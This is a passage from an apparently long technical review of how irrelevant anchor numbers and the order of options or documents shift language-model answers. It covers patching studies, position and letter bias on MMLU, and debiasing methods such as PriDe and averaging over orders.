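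Some of the asymmetry remains under the stricter control. The total variation distance was larger after high anchors than after low ones in all four models, for example 0.26 against 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B. But in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the low anchor moved the average estimate by 6.3% of the range of the options and the high anchor by 2.3%. The anchors are also not always equally far from the truth. For Gandhi's age, the low anchor is 14 years too low and the high anchor is one year too high.

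### Does certainty explain resistance?

Certainty could predict small shifts without making a model less sensitive to the anchor. In the three-candidate example, the anchor multiplied the odds of 79 against each of the other ages by e (about 2.72), which adds 1 to the log-odds. Suppose the model had instead started with a probability of 0.90 for 78 and 0.05 for each of the others. The same change in the odds would give 0.829 for 78, 0.046 for 70 and 0.125 for 79. The distance would be 0.075, less than a third of the earlier 0.24. 78 would also still be the most likely answer, whereas in the first case 79 became more likely than 78.

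Experiments with hints suggest that this arithmetic matters in practice. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), three reasoning models received hints attributed to a professor, a friend or a dog. The log-odds of the suggested answer rose by nearly the same amount whether that answer had been likely or unlikely without the hint. A line relating the log-odds with a hint to the log-odds without one had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 for every model and source; a slope of 1 would mean that the increase was constant. The professor's hints raised the log-odds more than the friend's and the dog's, which had nearly identical effects.

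These slopes cover answers with an initial probability between 0.1 and 0.9. When the probability is closer to 1, the number of sampled answers limits how large the measured log-odds can be, so the experiment provides little evidence about the most certain answers. Hints also differ from slot machine numbers because they recommend an answer.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more general equation for how new evidence changes the odds of the answer it supports against another candidate:

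log-odds with the evidence = (1 + a) × log-odds without it + tilt

The tilt is the push from the evidence, and a is how much the model reweights its earlier preference. If a is 0, certainty protects an answer only because overturning it takes a stronger push. If a is positive, the model also gives more weight to its earlier preference once the evidence arrives, so certainty gives extra protection. The slopes near 1 in the hint experiment correspond roughly to a near 0. Owusu and Feldman report changes in probability, not log-odds, so their results cannot distinguish these two cases.

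A mathematical limit also links concentrated answers to resistance. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define a question's susceptibility as the average reduction in uncertainty about the model's answer once we know which context came before the question:

susceptibility = H(answer) − H(answer, given the context)

H is entropy, which measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. It is about 1.09 for the uncertain model in the Gandhi example and 0.39 for the certain one. Since entropy cannot be negative, susceptibility cannot exceed the first term. However, that term is computed from the answer probabilities averaged over all contexts, so contexts strong enough to overturn an answer the model is certain of would also raise the limit.

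Du and colleagues also found that a model was less susceptible on questions about people, places or other things that appeared often in its training data. Familiarity could therefore cause both high certainty and resistance. If so, raising a model's certainty alone might not make it more resistant.

Advice from another model shows more directly how an answer given with high confidence changes. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model had chosen the other latitude, and stated that model's accuracy. In the main comparison, they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

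Advice with a stated accuracy of 50% was no better than a coin toss, so an ideal reasoner would have ignored it, but Gemma changed its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. With a stated accuracy of 70%, an ideal reasoner would switch only if its confidence was below 0.70, but Gemma tended to switch at any confidence below about 0.96. The switching rate fell sharply around 0.77 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. A constant shift in log-odds against the initial answer would also overturn most answers below some level of confidence and few above it, so the sharp drop does not show that confident answers are specially protected.

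Gemma resisted opposing advice more when its own first answer was visible. The advice changed its answer in 39.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 85.0% when it was hidden. Displaying the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21. The questions were the same in both conditions, so a model's resistance can change while its knowledge stays the same. But the displayed answer was also an extra cue, so confidence may not explain the whole effect.

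A stronger test would change the model's internal certainty and then present the same anchor. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed a model's certainty but measured how often it declined to answer. They recorded the activations of Gemma 3 27B, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt. They averaged these separately over 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while giving the model 500 other questions. Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of them at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest.

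Owusu and Feldman did not test this kind of intervention, so certainty has so far been shown only to predict resistance to anchors, not to cause it. An experiment on anchors would also have to measure changes in log-odds, because the same change in log-odds produces a smaller change in probability when certainty is higher.

### Patching and the early layers

A model's certainty predicts which answers an anchor will move, but it doesn't explain how the anchor affects the answer. All the models in these studies are transformers, which process a prompt in a series of layers. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately. Each attention head and MLP adds its output to a running total for the token, which later components read. After the last layer, the model uses the total at the final position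 to compute the logits for the next token.

Activation patching tests which of these internal values affect the answer. Researchers run a model on two versions of a prompt, copy some of the values from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes. If copying the values at one place restores the first run's answer, that place carries information the answer depends on.

Huang and colleagues applied a form of this method, called causal tracing, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They randomly chose ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring, six of them two-step and four one-step. For each question they made three kinds of run:

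1. In the clean run, the model processed the full prompt, including the anchor, and the researchers saved its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the initial values of key tokens, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back the clean activation for one token at one layer.

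They scored each restoration by how much closer it brought the model's output to that of the clean run:

recovery = KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, restored)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is 0 when they are identical. A high recovery means that the restored activation matters for the answer.

In the two-step questions, restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" had a clear effect in the attention components, but only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. The model's first reply, "Higher" or "Lower", had hardly any effect. In the one-step questions, the tokens of the irrelevant number had some effect, though less than the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect that arises while the model is combining neighbouring tokens into larger units of meaning.

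Recovery in this experiment measures only how much a token contributes to the answer. It does not measure how far the anchor moved the answer, because the clean run already contained the anchor and Huang and colleagues did not compare it with a run without one. The focus on early layers may also be due partly to the positions they examined. Information about a number starts at the number's own position, and attention heads later carry it to the final position, where the model produces its answer. They did not report the final position separately, so they could have missed an effect that continued there in later layers.

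### From single components to pathways

Owusu and colleagues compared prompts that differed only in the anchor. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct value and both anchors. The model had to reply with a letter, so the researchers could read each option's logit from a single token. They then calculated the difference between the logits of the correct option and the anchor option:

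m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

Suppose the correct option has a logit of 12 on the control prompt and the anchor option has a logit of 9. Then m is 3, and the odds favour the correct option by about 20 to 1. If the anchor changes the logits to 11.5 and 10, the correct option is still more likely, but m falls to 1.5 and the odds to about 4.5 to 1.

On average, m fell after both anchors in all four models. After high anchors, the average fall ranged from 0.31 in Llama-3.1-8B to 7.10 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The falls were larger in the instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, so post-training did not make these models less sensitive to the anchor by this measure.

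A fall in m is a useful stand-in for anchoring only if it correlates with a shift in the model's estimate. For high anchors, the correlation was 0.73 in the Qwen base model and 0.75 in the Llama base model, but only 0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The internal results for the instruct model are therefore weaker evidence about anchoring.

The next step was to find which parts of the model caused m to fall. Patching every part separately would take a very large number of runs, so the researchers estimated the effects with attribution patching:

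estimated effect = (activation with anchor − activation on control prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which m changes when the activation changes slightly. A part gets a high score if the anchor changes its activation and m is sensitive to that change. Node attribution scores each component, such as an attention head. Edge attribution scores each connection between components, such as the one from an attention head to a later MLP. The researchers also tested a version of each method that averages the gradient over a series of steps between the two prompts, because a gradient at one point can be misleading.

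These scores are estimates, so the researchers tested them by intervening in the model. They kept the highest-scoring parts, called a circuit, at their values from the control prompt and replaced everything else with values from the anchored prompt. The faithfulness of the circuit is the share of the lost logit difference that it recovers:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) / (m with everything kept − m with nothing kept)

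In the example above, m is 3 with everything kept and 1.5 with nothing kept. A circuit that brings it to 2.7 has a faithfulness of 1.2/1.5, or 0.8.

The researchers calculated faithfulness for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the parts, and summarised the results as the area under the curve. A score near 1 means even small circuits recover most of the difference. The table shows the range of scores across the four models and both anchors.

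| Parts scored | Single gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.36–0.67 | 0.60–0.71 |
| Connections | 0.84–0.96 | 0.92–0.97 |

Random sets of connections scored between 0.25 and 0.33. Connections between components recovered the effect much better than whole components did. This makes sense if one attention head sends useful information to some later components and the anchor's effect to others, because keeping or replacing the whole head affects both. Connections have the same advantage in other tasks, so it is not specific to anchoring.

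The models processed low and high anchors through similar pathways. Among the top 5% of connections, about two thirds were the same for both anchors in each model. Circuits found with one anchor worked almost as well on the other, with scores between 0.93 and 0.98. This suggests that a model's mechanisms for raising and lowering estimates overlap.

Base and instruction-tuned models also shared about 65% of their top connections, but small circuits transferred less reliably between them. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.92 in that model, compared with 0.29 for the connections that ranked highest in its instruction-tuned version. Transfer was usually better for high anchors, and larger circuits did well in both cases. The number of shared connections therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a small circuit will work in another model, and anyone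 who tries to reduce anchoring by changing specific pathways would have to find them again after post-training.

### Early in Llama, later in Qwen

The two studies of internal mechanisms agree about Llama models. Owusu and colleagues added up the scores of the connections that start in each layer and found that, in the Llama models, the scores were concentrated in the earlier layers and dropped sharply after the middle. Huang and colleagues, who studied only a Llama model, also found the effect before the middle layers.

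Anchoring appeared shallow in the Llama models, but in the Qwen models the scores were spread over the middle and later layers, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Within each model, the scores followed nearly the same pattern across layers for low and high anchors, with correlations above 0.99. The depth of the effect therefore seems to depend much more on the model family than on the direction of the anchor.

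Even on Llama, the studies agree only loosely, because they measured different things. Huang and colleagues restored tokens after adding noise and looked at the whole output, while Owusu and colleagues compared matched prompts and looked at two logits. Different patching methods and measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model, according to work by Zhang and Nanda cited in the survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025).

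Experiments with images suggest that detecting an anchor and following it are separate. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) added text such as "Rate this image as 8/10" to 700 street scenes and asked models to rate each scene's visual appeal from 0 to 10. For five models, Shalankin trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to identify the number in the picture. The classifiers first reached about 95% accuracy between layers 4 and 12, depending on the model.

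A classifier could read the anchor number in Gemma-4-E4B by layer 6, but the model was the least affected of the six whose ratings Shalankin tested. The anchors accounted for 18% of the variation in its ratings, compared with 77% in Qwen3-VL-8B, the most affected. A classifier can show that information about the anchor is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

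### The limits of multiple-choice tests

The number of options can change the anchoring effect. Owusu and colleagues repeated their behavioural test with two to nine options and counted the questions on which both anchors moved the estimate in the expected direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this happened on 66% of questions with nine options but only 2% with two. With two options, the high anchor lowered that model's average estimate by 42% of the range. The researchers chose nine options because longer lists gave more stable results, but the pathways they found may still be partly specific to choosing from a list.

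The multiple-choice test cannot show whether the same pathways operate when a model makes a free estimate, since the model must then generate the digits itself and may settle on a value that no list would have included. It also cannot show what happens when a model reasons first, because the four models had to reply immediately with a letter. In a chain of thought, an anchor could influence an early step, and the model could then correct the error or build on it.

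The models are also small by current standards, at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen and Llama differ from each other even at this size, so much larger models may not use the same layers. And m compares only two of the nine options, so a circuit that restores m may not restore the probabilities of the other seven.

### Could the model simply be copying the number?

Some of the pull may come from a general tendency to repeat tokens from the prompt, which Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call contextual entrainment. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, they found that language models give a higher logit to any token that has already appeared, even a random one. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. A distracting token typically became 10 to 100 times more probable, though its initial probability was usually very low.

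They traced the effect to a small share of the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. When they switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads for questions about capital cities, the average gap between the logits of the correct and the distracting answer rose from 7.69 to 13.20, and the model's performance on other tasks changed little. Each type of question had its own set of heads, but Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found that the sets have a common core. In the same model, 80 heads chosen on a mixture of 19 types of relation reduced the effect about as well as heads chosen for each type separately.

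Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models with whole sentences and found that the tendency was weaker in larger models. Larger models tended to show less anchoring on SynAnchors too, although they also know more of the answers.

A model can copy an anchor outright. When Shalankin asked Qwen3-VL-8B for a rating without reasoning, it returned the number in the picture for anchors of 2, 4, 6 and 8. But the text in the picture reads like an instruction, so the model may have been following it.

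If a model copies the anchor when making an ordinary estimate, an anchor of 79 should make the answer 79 more likely without favouring 77 over 70. If the model instead treats the anchor as a rough indication of size, nearby values should also become more likely. The average estimates that Owusu and Feldman report cannot distinguish these patterns, because the anchor was one of the nine candidate answers and a higher probability on that answer alone could have moved the average.

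The multiple-choice results are harder to explain by copying alone. The model answers with a letter, so a higher logit for the token "49" does not directly favour the option that contains 49. The control prompt also lists 49 among its options. To produce the effect, the model has to connect the slot machine's number with the matching option and then favour that option's letter. Running an anchoring test with the heads found by Niu and colleagues switched off would show how much of the effect depends on copying.

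## How the order of options and documents changes answers

Researchers can delete an irrelevant number from a prompt, but a list always has some order, so they measure the effect of order by showing a model the same options or documents in several orders and comparing its answers. If the answers differ, the model may favor a certain position or option letter. Or it may favor neither and give different answers even when the order stays the same.

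### Position, letter and instability

Suppose models must choose which of four metals melts at the lowest temperature, and the correct answer is tin. The table shows how three invented models would respond to three versions of the options. One always picks the first line, one always picks the letter A, and one always picks tin.

| Options as listed | Picks the first line | Picks the letter A | Picks tin |
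|---|---|---|---|
| A tin, B lead, C zinc, D silver | tin | tin | tin |
| A silver, B tin, C lead, D zinc | silver | silver | tin |
| D tin, A lead, B zinc, C silver | tin | lead | tin |

All three models answer the standard version correctly, so their answers don't show how they chose. When the text moves and the letters stay in place, both biased models give the same wrong answer, which reveals that they are biased but not how their biases differ. Moving the letters while the text stays in place distinguishes the two, because the model that prefers the first line still answers tin and the one that prefers A switches to lead.

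An unstable model might answer tin, lead and tin without favouring any line or letter. Over many questions it would choose every letter about equally often, so a count of its choices would look unbiased. Some changes in its answers may be unrelated to order, since a model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same prompt. Researchers therefore have to repeat some prompts unchanged as well as reorder them.

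Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the option letters independently of the text. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the groups. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, this was 5.5 percentage points for gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Shuffling the letters only reduced it to 5.1, but removing them and asking for the option's text reduced it to 1.0, so most of this model's bias came from the letters.

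Position mattered more in some other models. Removing the letters reduced the deviation only from 8.5 to 7.0 in Llama-30B and raised it from 7.5 to 9.6 in Llama-2-13B, where the preferences for certain letters and certain positions may have partly cancelled out. The comparison is less clean for these open models because, without letters, the researchers had to choose answers differently, by scoring the probability of each option's whole text.

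The preferred letter also differs between models. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most often. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies and finds that researchers agree option bias exists but still disagree about its direction.

### Moving the correct answer from A to D

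In 2023, the order of answer options could have a large effect on test scores. Llama-30B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated this test on newer models. They placed the correct answer to each of the 14,042 MMLU questions at A, then at B, C and D, which made 56,168 prompts per run. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the experiment measures position and letter preferences together. The eight models ranged from 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B) to 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4) and included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Thinking mode was off in the main experiments.

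The models either answered directly or reasoned first when told "Let's think step by step". The researchers tested both methods with no examples in the prompt and with five answered questions as examples. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the positions with the highest and lowest accuracy.

| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
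|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model greatly reduces position bias. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. For the four largest models, 13 of the 16 gaps were below 10 points. But beyond the smallest model, the gaps did not shrink steadily as the models got larger. Averaged over the four settings, the gap was 3.8 points for Qwen3-32B, 6.6 for Qwen3-235B and 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4.

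Reasoning step by step narrowed the gap more consistently, in 13 of the 16 comparisons with direct answers. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 with five examples, where the gap grew from 2.2 to 8.1. The same technique had barely helped gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023, reducing Zheng and colleagues' measure from 5.5 to 4.5.

The examples widened the gap considerably in three models, possibly because the correct answers in the examples were unevenly spread across the letters. In DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points. Zheng and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which GPT-3's answers depended on the examples in its prompt because it favoured certain answers. Li and colleagues' results show that examples can still change a model's preferences. They did not reorder their examples, so their results don't show how much the order matters in current models.

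Order effects were often larger in other languages. The researchers took 25 questions per subject from translated versions of MMLU, or 1,425 questions per language, and asked the models to reason step by step.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
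| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in every language. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, which brought its average over the four languages other than English to 9.2, the same as Qwen3-8B's. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic but less than 4 in the other languages. These outliers are far too large to be due to chance, and the study does not explain them. However, an unstable model with no preferred position could produce gaps of one or two points by chance in a sample of this size.

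Many answers can change even when the gap in accuracy between two orderings is small. If moving the correct option from A to D turns 100 of a model's right answers into wrong ones and 100 of its wrong answers into right ones, the gap is zero.

### Are thinking models "nearly immune"?

Li and colleagues describe thinking models as "nearly immune" to position bias. Their evidence is a set of charts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with thinking mode on and off. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied less across positions when it was thinking. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even without thinking, so thinking could remove little bias, and it lowered the model's overall accuracy. The tables of gaps cover only non-thinking models, so the claim rests mainly on the improvement in one model.

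A harder task gave a very different result. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the sounder of two proposals for machine learning experiments. One described an experiment from a published paper. The other was the same text with a flaw added, which typically changed 2% of about 1,050 words. Each model compared 1,858 pairs in both orders and reasoned before each choice.

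With two options, a model that is right in only one order must have picked the same position both times. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 47% of the pairs, DeepSeek-V4 on 24%, GPT-5.2 on 21%, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14% each. DeepSeek-V4 is one of the two models behind the "nearly immune" claim. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models in the test, was right in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs.

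Models that were right in only one order were usually right when the sound proposal came first. Guessing would not produce this pattern, so it suggests a preference for the first position or for the letter A that went with it. The rates of order-dependent answers are probably higher than on ordinary comparisons because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models solved in both orders. Expert reviews also suggest that the altered proposal was not clearly worse in about 14% of the pairs, which leaves less basis for choosing between the two proposals in those pairs.

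Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the sound proposal in one order and the flawed one in the other. In those cases, its reasoning for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several models wrote more reasoning and reported less confidence when the sound proposal came second. More reasoning effort raised the share of pairs that each model judged correctly in both orders.

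MMLU questions usually have one clearly correct option, but these proposals were nearly identical. Thinking may therefore remove most of the order effect when it leads to a clear answer, but much less when the options remain close.

### The middle of a long prompt

The order of documents matters when a model has to find an answer in one of them. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the document containing the answer to different places in a long prompt. Models did worse when that document was in the middle, and they report that the loss could exceed 20 points for GPT-3.5.

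Li and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They put that document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. The largest gap between positions was 9.8 points, for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish. For the four largest models, the gaps ranged from 1.2 to 6.3 points across the four languages, and from 2.1 to 2.7 in English.

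Most models still did better when the document was near the beginning or the end, so the old pattern persists in a much weaker form. The smallest gaps may be due to chance. If moving the document from one place to another switches 10% of 500 answers between right and wrong at random, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the largest difference among five places will often be 2 points or more.

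The test was also fairly easy. The researchers picked the other 19 documents at random, so most were probably unrelated to the question, whereas a search engine would return related ones. The results may not hold for documents on the same subject or for much longer prompts.

Thinking made the two DeepSeek models' accuracy vary less across positions. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly in more positions with thinking on. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and missed the most relevant document in 18. They found no clear reason for the other 22. The 65 could include questions that the model got wrong in all five positions without thinking and right in all five with it, so order had no effect in either case. The analysis therefore explains the gain in accuracy better than it explains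 the smaller effect of order.

### Averaging over orders

One cause of order effects is that most models process each token using only the tokens before it. Users who cannot change this can still ask the same question in several orders and average the probabilities each option receives:

P(option) = average over orders of P(the letter beside that option)

Suppose a model gives option X a probability of 0.70 when X comes first and 0.40 when Y comes first. It picks whichever option comes first. The average of the two probabilities for X is 0.55, so the combined answer is X, regardless of which order the user started with. Averaging removes the effect of order here, but X may still be wrong.

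Four options have 24 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Using only rotations, such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, puts each option beside every letter once and takes only four runs for four options and ten for ten. Companies that sell access to their models rarely reveal the probabilities of answers, so Didenko and colleagues regard reordering as the only practical remedy for models that return just text. Users can then count the answers instead of averaging probabilities.

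Reordering answer options cannot remove cues in their wording, which stays the same in every position. In a test described in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), three models chose among the answers to 400 legal questions without seeing the questions. Averaging over all four positions of the correct answer changed their accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points compared with a single order.

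A model can also score each option separately, which removes the order. Ebadian and colleagues asked models to rate each proposal this way from 0 to 100. Every model became less accurate, by 4 to 19 points. The most accurate, Opus 5, rated the sound proposal higher in 68.8% of pairs. Opus 4.6 had the smallest loss, probably because separate scoring removed the strong order effect in its comparisons. Removing the order effect this way can therefore reduce accuracy, because the model can no longer compare the two texts directly.

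### Estimating a letter preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues developed a cheaper correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that a model's preference for a letter and its belief in the option beside that letter multiply together:

observed probability of a letter ∝ prior for the letter × belief in the option beside it

The prior is the model's preference for the letter regardless of the text. PriDe estimates it without using the correct answers:

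1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each letter, average the logarithms of its probabilities over the rotations. Every option has appeared beside every letter once, so the options add the same amount to each letter's average. Any remaining difference between the letters comes from the prior.
3. Turn these averages into probabilities with softmax, then average the results over the sample to get one prior for each letter.
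4. Ask the remaining questions once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the prior is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of B, C and D. On a new question, the model gives A 0.48, B 0.36, and C and D 0.08 each. Dividing each probability by its prior and rescaling gives about 0.32 for A and 0.47 for B, so the answer changes from A to B.

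With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs 1.15 runs per question on average, compared with four for using all the rotations. On ARC, a set of science questions, PriDe reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across letters by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points, averaged over 20 models. Using all the rotations reduced the deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe mostly changed answers that the model had given with low confidence, where a modest preference for a letter is enough to change the answer.

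PriDe does not separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. A is always the first option, so a preference for the first position becomes part of the prior for A. PriDe also applies the same average prior to every remaining question, so it cannot remove a preference that varies between questions. It also needs the probability of each option, which Zheng and colleagues could only approximate for gpt-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers to each prompt.

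### What a lower bias score shows

Researchers often judge such remedies by how evenly a model's answers are spread over the letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that this measure combines two different behaviours. They asked every question once per rotation. If a model keeps choosing the same option, that option appears beside each letter once, so the answers are spread evenly. Only questions on which the model changes its choice can make the overall spread uneven. This gives an exact formula:

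bias score = flip rate × skew

The bias score is the standard deviation of each letter's share of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The skew is the same standard deviation as the bias score, but calculated only on the questions where the chosen option changes.

Two models can have the same bias score even if order affects their answers very differently. Suppose one model changes its choice on 20% of questions, and on those questions it picks A 55% of the time and each of the other letters 15% of the time. Its skew is 0.173 and its bias score is 0.035. Another model changes its choice on 80% of questions, but on those it picks A only 32.5% of the time and each of the other letters 22.5% of the time. Its skew is 0.043 and its bias score is also 0.035, although order affects four times as many of its answers.

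Ok and colleagues compared remedies on 41 versions of open models and 12 sets of questions. Besides PriDe, they tested a method that presents each question's options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. The table gives averages for questions with at least three options. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters for the correct answer, and a rank reversal is a pair of models that swap ranks when the options are rotated.

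| Remedy | Accuracy gap (points) | Pairs with a rank reversal | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in questions always wrong on the same option (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversed order | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversed order | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversed order narrowed the accuracy gap by similar amounts. PriDe mainly reduced the skew towards particular letters and hardly changed the flip rate. The reversed order prevented about a third of the flips. It swaps A with D and B with C, which cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D. It doesn't cancel a preference for A and D over B and C, because the model favours the two letters in each pair equally.

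After the reversed order, about two in five of the answers that stopped changing settled on a wrong option, usually the one the model had already chosen most often across the different orders. A lower bias score may mean that a model changes its answers less often, or only that its changes are more evenly spread, but neither makes the answers correct.

More accurate models had much lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95). This is partly arithmetic, because a model that changes its choice must be wrong in at least one order. With four options and an average accuracy of 90%, a model can change its choice on at most 40% of questions. But models also changed their choices more often when their two leading options had similar probabilities, even among questions they got wrong in every order. This matches Owusu and Feldman's finding that certainty predicts resistance to anchors better than accuracy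 does.

Testing only four rotations of the options misses some order effects. When Ok and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% for the rotations alone.

They also tested three newer OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions with one-letter answers. This time they asked each question twice with the options in the same order, as well as with the options in different orders. GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers differed on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it changed. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for GPT-6 Luna. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear effect of order beyond its ordinary variation. Ebadian and colleagues asked each question only once per order, so some of the changes they found may be ordinary variation, although that would not explain the preference for the first proposal.

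### When models write the questions

Models also favour certain positions for the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten language models to write questions on school subjects and news articles, and asked five image-capable models to write questions about pictures. Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all the models put it at D too rarely.

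Removing the letters made the models put the correct answer first more often. By contrast, when Zheng and colleagues had models answer questions, removing the letters reduced the bias in most of them. Asking for a balanced distribution helped, especially in larger models and those that reason first. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro became almost perfectly balanced on the news articles, while smaller models remained uneven.

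A model may partly determine the position of the correct answer before it writes any options. Tang and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' activations during the question text, and the classifiers predicted the correct answer's position better than chance. They then changed the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to push answers from A to B. At the most effective layer, this moved the correct answer in just over 22% of 200 questions, which is evidence that the activations influence the position in this small model.

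When a language model writes a multiple-choice test and puts too many correct answers in one position, it can raise the score of any model that prefers that position. If 40 of 100 correct answers are at B, a model that always chooses B scores 40% without reading the questions, compared with 25% on a balanced test with four options. Test developers can prevent this by shuffling the options after the model writes them.

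## Model designs that ignore order

Averaging answers over several orders leaves the model itself as sensitive to order as before. Some researchers instead change how the model processes the prompt, so that the order of the options or documents cannot affect the answer. They can do this because a transformer gets information about order only from the causal mask and the positional encodings.

### How a transformer represents order

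An attention head updates each token with a weighted average of the tokens it may attend to. For token i, it computes a score z(i, j) for each such token j, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to add up the tokens' value vectors v(j):

output(i) = Σ w(i, j) v(j)

A sum is the same in any order, so attention alone could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

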